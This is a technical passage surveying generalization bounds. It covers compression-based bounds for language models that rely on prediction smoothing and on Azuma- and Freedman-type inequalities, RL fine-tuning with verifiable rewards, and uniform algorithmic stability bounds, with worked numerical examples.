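For a sub-exponential loss, the square-root bound on R_n − R holds only if |h| log 2 + log(1/δ) is at most nν²/(2b²), where |h| is the length of the model's description in bits. With exponential losses, n = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, |h| can be at most 356 bits. An uncompressed network needs millions, so these bounds depend on how far one can compress a trained model without ruining its performance.

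### Bounds for language models

A language model assigns probabilities to the next token, a word or piece of a word, and is trained on the log-loss. This loss is sub-exponential for a correct model, but a trained model is never exactly correct. In *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023) state that the log-loss has no obvious sub-Gaussian or other well-understood tail. They therefore bound the loss with prediction smoothing, which mixes a share α of the uniform distribution over the V possible tokens into the predictions, as in the earlier example with 1%. The loss then lies in an interval of length log₂(1 + (1 − α)V/α) bits, so Hoeffding's inequality applies without a threshold. A larger α shortens the interval but worsens the predictions. The researchers can tune α after training because the description of the model includes it.

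They treat whole documents as the independent examples, since tokens within a document depend on one another. This leaves so few examples that only extreme compression gives a useful bound. Their method, SubLoRA, trains a short list of numbers that a fixed random map expands into low-rank changes to the initial weights, then rounds and compresses the list. The table shows the results, in bits per token, for a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters. Uniform guessing would give 15.62.

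| Training method | Bound | Loss on held-out text |
|---|---|---|
| SubLoRA | 12.12 | 10.53 |
| Low-rank changes only | 13.09 | 11.21 |
| Random map only | 14.59 | 13.85 |
| Ordinary training | 70.76 | 4.35 |

The best model has a vacuous bound, and the models with informative bounds often produce ungrammatical text. The method also works for larger models, with a bound of 12.01 at 849 million parameters.

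*Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues, 2024) counts tokens instead of documents. Azuma's inequality allows this because it extends Hoeffding's to sequences in which each term may depend on earlier ones, provided that each term's deviation from its expected value given the past is bounded. The bound has the same form, with the number of tokens as n. With this change, ordinary rounding of the weights compresses models enough to give informative bounds, even for models as large as LLaMA2-70B. As a rough check, 70 billion weights at 2 bits each take 97 billion nats to describe. With the 1.2 trillion tokens in the dataset used, 1% smoothing and LLaMA2's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the penalty is about 4.3 bits per token, compared with a loss of 15 bits per token for uniform guessing.

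The left side of this bound is the expected loss when one redraws each token given the context that preceded it in the training data. It is narrower than the risk because it doesn't cover new contexts. Lotfi and colleagues defend it by showing that an approximation of it has a 97.9% correlation with the accuracy of GPT-2 models on other tasks.

Azuma's inequality ignores the variance of the loss. Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, use an inequality of the type David Freedman proved in 1975, which is to Azuma's as Bernstein's is to Hoeffding's. Write C for the number of nats in the description per training token, plus a negligible confidence term. The permitted gap is

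ΔC + Σ√C

where Δ limits how far the loss can exceed a reference value, and Σ measures the spread of the loss and can be computed from the data. The reference value is the loss the model would expect if its own predictions were correct.

Smoothing enters through Δ. Finzi and colleagues choose α close to C/(1 + C), and bound the loss of the smoothed, rounded model by the training loss of the original model plus

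C log V + √(2C) + Σ√C + (loss from rounding)

In the worked example, V is 50,000, each weight takes 3 bits and there are 20 training tokens per parameter, so C is about 1/9. The four terms are about 1.2, 0.5, 0.03 and 0.1, for a total of 1.8 nats per token. The training loss is about 2 nats, and the bound would become vacuous at about 11 nats.

The linear term gives the tighter bound for these models. With C = 1/9 and α = 0.1, ΔC is about 1.5 nats, whereas Azuma's square-root term would be 3.1. Σ levels off at about 0.27 as model size increases, according to measurements on Pythia, a family of open language models. With that value, ΔC exceeds Σ√C once C passes about 0.0004. Models trained with 20 tokens per parameter are far beyond this point, so their bounds depend mainly on the scale of the loss and hardly on its variance. The bounds remain informative because C is small compared with 1.

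The unbounded loss still adds a term to this bound, √(2C), which comes from smoothing. Finzi and colleagues estimate from the models' loss curves that the information in a model grows roughly like the square root of its size, more slowly than the training data. C would then shrink with scale, and √(2C) would eventually become the largest term. They speculate that a more sophisticated treatment of the unbounded loss could remove this term.

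In newer work on language models, *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) keeps the smoothing step, using the same mixture with a uniform distribution. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, study fine-tuning in which a program checks each answer and returns a bounded reward, so no tail problem arises. Because the pretrained model is fixed before fine-tuning, only the update needs a description.

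Because the model's answers are random, Zhu and colleagues must also bound a second source of error. They write each sampled answer as a fixed function of the prompt, the model and some random noise whose distribution doesn't depend on the model, which allows the usual union bound. For m prompts, k answers per prompt and an update of c bits, the reward on new prompts falls short of the training reward by at most

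Δ (1 + 1/√k) √( (c log 2 + 2 log c + log(2/δ)) / 2m )

where Δ is now the range of the reward. The term 2 log c pays for making the descriptions prefix-free. With c = 100 bits, m = 5,000, a reward between 0 and 1 and many answers per prompt, this is 0.09 at δ = 0.05. In tests on mathematics, programming, general-knowledge reasoning and database queries, their guaranteed accuracy was 9–51% above that of the base model and within 6–11% of the fine-tuned model's measured accuracy.

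### Algorithmic stability

Another approach, uniform stability, needs neither a prior nor a code. A training rule is uniformly γ-stable if replacing one training example changes the loss of the resulting model by at most γ on every possible example.

Let W be the model trained on the sample, and W′ the model trained after replacing example i with a fresh one. W′ was trained without example i, so its expected loss on that example equals the expected risk of W. The expected gap is therefore the average amount by which the loss on a training example rises when a fresh example replaces it in training. This identity requires only a finite mean. In the first section's least-squares example with d = 50 and n = 100, the rise is about 1.5. If the rule is γ-stable, the expected gap is at most γ.

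Some rules are stable regardless of the number of parameters. Suppose each loss is convex in w and has slope at most L, and training minimises R_n(w) + (μ/2)‖w‖² for some μ > 0. Because of the penalty, replacing one example moves the minimiser by at most 2L/(μn), so γ is at most 2L²/(μn). For logistic regression with inputs of length at most 1, μ = 0.1 and n = 10,000, γ is at most 0.002 for any number of weights.

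A bound that holds with high probability is harder. For a loss between 0 and M, Olivier Bousquet and André Elisseeff showed in 2002 that the gap is at most of order γ√(n log(1/δ)) + M√(log(1/δ)/n). Later papers reduced the first term to γ log n log(1/δ). Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen (2026), in *Algorithmic Stability I*, remove the remaining log n and obtain

γ log(1/δ) + M √( log(1/δ) / n )

up to constants. They also prove that no better bound can hold for all stable rules. In the logistic example at δ = 0.05, and leaving out the constants, the first term falls from 0.35 in the 2002 bound to 0.055 and now to 0.006. The loss of the trained model is at most about 3.7, so the second term is 0.065 and dominates.

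The second term comes from a single function, the loss averaged over all the models that training might return, so it contains log(1/δ) rather than log(N/δ). If every model's loss were sub-exponential with parameters (ν, b), then by Jensen's inequality this average would be too, with the same parameters. Its threshold would then matter only at extreme confidence levels or for very small samples, as with a model fixed in advance.

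Unbounded losses can violate the stability assumption. In the regression example, the difference between the squared errors of two different weight vectors grows without limit as the inputs grow, so no finite γ exists. Capping the loss makes it bounded, but the result then bounds only the risk of the capped loss. Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen point to a 2026 framework by Lei and colleagues that covers unbounded losses. It allows the change from replacing an example to be random, with a finite moment of some order, and gives a tail bound that is the sum of an exponential part and a polynomial part. A polynomial tail would ruin a union bound over an exponentially large cover, but with stability the bound has to hold only at the confidence level δ that the modeller wants for the trained model.
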